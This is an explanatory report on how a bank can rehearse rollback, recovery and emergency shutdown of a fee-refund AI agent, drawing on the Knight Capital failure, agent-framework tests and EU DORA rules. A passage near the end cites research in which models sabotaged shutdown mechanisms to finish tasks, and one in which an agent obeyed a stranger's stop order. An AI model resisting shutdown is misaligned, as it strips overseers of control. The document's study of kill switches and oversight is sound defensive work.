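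On 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to the market long after it had bought or sold enough.

Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt at a fix, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Customers' orders still arrived with the flag set, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

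The fault turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but no program stopped orders when the account exceeded it. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. This lesson is more useful to a bank with an agent because it applies even when nobody understands the fault. Staff should stop the postings before looking for the cause.

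Both teams also expected the old software to behave as it had before, even though something around it had changed. The fee-refund agent's bank could make the same mistake. Suppose this month's refund tool uses a fee code that last month's version assigned to a different charge. If engineers reinstall last month's version while requests are waiting, it may refund the wrong fees. The bank should therefore test each removal with the exact versions involved and a realistic queue of requests.

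### Recovery objectives

Banks usually set two targets for recovering from a failure. The recovery time objective is the longest a service may be unavailable. The recovery point objective is the longest period of data the bank is prepared to lose, counting back from the failure. If a ledger with a two-hour recovery time objective and a five-minute recovery point objective fails at 3 pm, it must be working by 5 pm and contain every entry posted up to 2:55. At 500 entries an hour, the missing five minutes could include 42 refunds.

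The fee-refund agent can have a long recovery time objective, perhaps two days, because most complaints can wait. But its idempotency keys need the same recovery point as the ledger. If the bank restored the keys from a copy an hour older than the ledger, 500 refunds of £35 each could post a second time, costing the bank £17,500.

Neither objective covers wrong entries. An agent that posts incorrect refunds all afternoon causes no downtime and loses no data, so the bank could meet both objectives while wrongly paying out up to £100,000 an hour. *Always-On Agents* found that researchers study rollback as a mechanism but almost never measure how well it works. The paper proposes planting faults in real systems, such as half-completed writes and retries with expired permissions, and scoring the recovery.

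### A rehearsal for the fee-refund agent

The bank can do much the same on the copy of the ledger it used for testing before release, with the agent running at its full 500 entries an hour:

1. Testers plant a known fault. At noon they load a fee schedule that omits one type of overdraft fee, so the agent starts refunding fees that the bank charged correctly. They record which refunds are wrong, but the staff who have to respond don't know what the fault is or when it will start.
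2. Staff detect the fault through their usual alarms and spot checks. If nobody notices within four hours, the testers reveal it, record a failure and carry on, because staff still need to practise the later steps.
3. The duty manager suspends the agent before anyone looks for the cause. From then on, the refund tool refuses its requests.
4. Security staff revoke the agent's credentials, in case a copy restarts by accident. Testers try the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work.
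5. Staff deal with half-finished work. They look up the idempotency key of each unanswered request to see whether the refund posted, cancel the requests that didn't, and hold any unsent letters.
6. Staff list the affected entries by searching for every decision that used the faulty schedule.
7. A separate program posts the reversing entries, starting with ten that staff check by hand.
8. The finance team reconciles the customer accounts with the general ledger and the audit log, then repeats this after the overnight batch.
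9. Staff write to the affected customers, using a test mailbox. Testers check that each letter matches the customer's corrected balance and interest.
10. The executive accountable for the agent approves a restart, at perhaps 20 entries an hour until staff have checked the first results.

The fifth step is the easiest to get wrong because engineers may want to restore the agent from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, and let it finish its own work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a restored agent may repeat an action it has already taken. If it words the repeated request slightly differently, the server may treat it as new. A key derived from the original fee prevents a second refund, but the agent could still send a second letter.

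Testers also need to imitate customers, since a copied ledger has none. A program can spend some of the mistaken credits soon after they arrive, at a rate based on real accounts. Suppose the agent posts 750 refunds during the fault, of which 120 are wrong, each for £35:

| Measure | How the bank calculates it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first wrong posting to the alarm that staff act on | 75 minutes |
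| Time to halt | From that alarm to the agent's last posting | 15 minutes |
| Share of entries found | Wrong entries that staff list, divided by all wrong entries | 114 of 120, or 95% |
| Money not recovered | Total of the wrong refunds, minus what the bank takes back | £1,050 of £4,200 |

The unrecovered £1,050 consists of £210 from the six entries that staff missed and £840 from 24 customers who had already spent the money. Staff could correct all 120 wrong refunds by reversing all 750, so testers should also count the correct refunds that staff reversed by mistake.

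The first two measures replace a guess in the bank's estimate of how much it could lose. With a £200 cap, the bank could lose at most £150,000 in 90 minutes at full speed. If a rehearsal takes four hours instead of the three the bank had assumed, the maximum loss rises from £300,000 to £400,000, and the bank should lower the agent's limits until it can respond faster.

A rehearsal can cause losses. In October 2011, Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend. One of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The fee-refund rehearsal should therefore end with a check that the faulty schedule exists nowhere outside the sandbox.

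### What a kill switch must reach

A kill switch stops an agent immediately, whether or not the agent has finished its task. Stopping the model is only part of this. As Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out, an agent may already have sent a payment instruction to another system, which will carry it out anyway. For the fee-refund agent, the switch has to deal with at least four kinds of continuing activity:

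| What may continue | Example | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Queued requests | Forty refunds are waiting for a slow ledger | The refund tool cancels any that haven't posted |
| Processes the agent started | A retry will run at 6 pm | The switch cancels it, using a register of tasks that the agent can't edit |
| Other agents | The complaints agent sends its requests to a second copy | The bank revokes the credentials of every copy |
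| Activity that the stop triggers | Monitoring software replaces any copy that stops responding | Staff turn off the automatic restart first |

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the last of these problems, in which a task starts because an agent stops sending a regular signal. Credentials need similar care if agents can pass authority to each other. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking a credential also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents.

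In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to keep a way to shut down agents in an emergency, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Gulf News adds that this may require cutting an agent's network access and its connection to the computers that run the model.

The stop controls in common agent software are less reliable than their names suggest. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. The test programs contained no language model, so any failure came from the framework. In all five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action, the pause stopped one action but let another from the same step go ahead. For example, an agent might propose a refund and a letter promising it in the same step. The letter would go out while the refund waited for a clerk's approval, so the customer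 would already have been promised the money if the clerk refused.

Khan also found that some actions took effect after someone had cancelled the run, and some happened twice when a paused run resumed. When he connected live models to unmodified frameworks, an action took effect despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The risk in ordinary use is probably lower, because on realistic customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time. His solution is to pass every action through a separate program. This added about a millisecond per write and blocked every failure he had measured. The refund tool can serve as that program for the fee-refund agent, provided there is no other route to the ledger.

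A stop also has to work if the agent resists it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. In more realistic scenarios with no such pressure, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. Neither figure predicts how often a bank's agent would resist, but both are good reasons to place the switch outside the model. The paper also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. A bank's agent should therefore be unable to act on a stop order in a customer's message.

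Bank staff can test the switch far more often than they can hold a full rehearsal. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends stopping an agent at each phase, such as while a tool is running, during the wait before a retry, or with an approval request open. Testers then check that no new action begins and no process is still running. They should repeat certain cases thirty times because some faults depend on timing. They should also order events by sequence number rather than timestamp, because two events can share a millisecond.

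### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave the work in a worse state than finishing it or never starting it. If the fee-refund agent stops after posting a refund but before closing the complaint, a clerk may find the complaint open and pay the customer again. The clerks' refund screen should therefore use the same idempotency keys as the agent.

A shutdown may also interrupt unrelated tasks. *Safe AI Evaluation* notes that incomplete records of an agent's tasks make it harder to stop only the affected work. Delays can then cause further failures, as they did at Ulster Bank, where the backlog from one day disrupted the next.

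How readily staff should stop an agent depends on what happens without it. Stopping a fee-refund agent unnecessarily for an hour delays 500 refunds, while an hour of undetected failure could cost £100,000. Anyone on duty should therefore be able to suspend this agent without asking permission, though restarting it should require two people. Stopping an agent that screens payments for fraud might force the bank to either let payments through unchecked or hold them all, so the bank would need a replacement ready before anyone stopped it.

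### Can staff take over?

During the 2012 failure, RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank couldn't rely on their customers' balances, so they let debit card holders spend up to £200 anyway. This was a good fallback because it kept an essential service running in a simpler form and limited what the banks could lose.

The obvious fallback for the fee-refund agent is to have clerks handle the complaints. If a complaint takes a clerk six minutes, 4,000 a day need 50 clerks. A bank that has kept only ten can handle 800 a day, so a three-day stop leaves a backlog of 9,600. The agent would need more than 19 extra hours at full speed to clear it. Extending the agent's working day for a week would be safer than raising its hourly limit, because the hours after a fault are the worst time to raise it.

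Clerks also lose practice if they see only the unusual complaints that the agent passes on. They may not know this year's fees or remember how to post a refund themselves. Perez notes that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs them. The bank can counter both problems by sending a random 2% of complaints to clerks each day, without the agent's involvement. That is 80 complaints, or one clerk's daily work, which ten clerks could take turns doing. The sample would also show whether clerks make fewer or more mistakes than the agent.

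A bank may need this fallback even if its agent works perfectly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, full access did not return until 1 July. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports on proposed US laws that could lead to more such interruptions. A bank can switch quickly to another supplier's model only if it has already tested that model on its complaints.

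### What the rules require

EU banks have to rehearse recovery by law. The European Union's DORA gives the main duties, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) adds detail:

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| DORA, 11 | Tests of recovery plans at least once a year, and after substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions |
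| DORA, 12 | Periodic tests of backups and restoration, a separate system for restoring data, and reconciliation afterwards |
| Delegated Regulation, 17 | Fall-back procedures, with named responsibilities, for abandoning a change or recovering from a failed one |
| Delegated Regulation, 24 | Recovery time and recovery point objectives for critical or important functions |
| Delegated Regulation, 25 | Tests with severe but plausible scenarios, including whether staff and suppliers can respond adequately |
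| Delegated Regulation, 26 | Conditions for starting and ending a recovery plan, and alternatives if the main method isn't feasible |

Article 9 of DORA also requires network connections that a firm can cut instantly, which would help it isolate an agent. The yearly test covers systems that support any function, so it includes the fee-refund agent even if the agent's function is unimportant. The bank sets most of its recovery targets itself. Article 24 of the Delegated Regulation requires central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, to recover their critical functions within two hours, but it sets no time limit for banks.

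The rules are better suited to systems that stop than to systems that keep running and make mistakes. Article 26 lists scenarios that banks must consider in every plan, including cyber-attacks, power cuts, insider attacks and staff shortages. The scenario closest to a faulty agent is one in which the quality of a critical function "deteriorates to an unacceptable level". A bank could rehearse the loss of a data centre every year, satisfy most of this list and never practise reversing 120 refunds. RBS's policy before 2012 had a similar bias towards outages.

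Rules written for AI add little guidance on stopping a system. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when a system may restart.

### What banks have disclosed

Little is publicly known about whether banks rehearse rollback or shutdown for their agents. In November 2026 the Hindustan Times reported, from unnamed sources, that US banks were reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent and identify any processes it had created. One source said banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because shutting down an agent can disrupt that work. The report names no bank that has run such a test and gives no results.

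JPMorganChase's letter to the FSB describes ways to halt an agent but defers manual fallback and recovery targets to "the future", when agents support critical services. That order is reasonable for an agent that summarises documents, but an agent that posts to customers' accounts needs a manual fallback from its first day.

Regulators have said more about markets than about ledgers. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech that it was probably unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action by an agent. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank is considering controls that could stop trading across a whole market.

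The lack of published results doesn't prove that banks are unprepared. Under the Delegated Regulation, banks report weaknesses found in continuity tests to their own management, and they have good reasons not to publish how long their agents could run unchecked. But outsiders can't yet compare how quickly banks can halt an agent, or tell how many wrong entries a bank would find. For now, a bank that wants to know what good performance looks like has to measure its own and try to improve at the next rehearsal.
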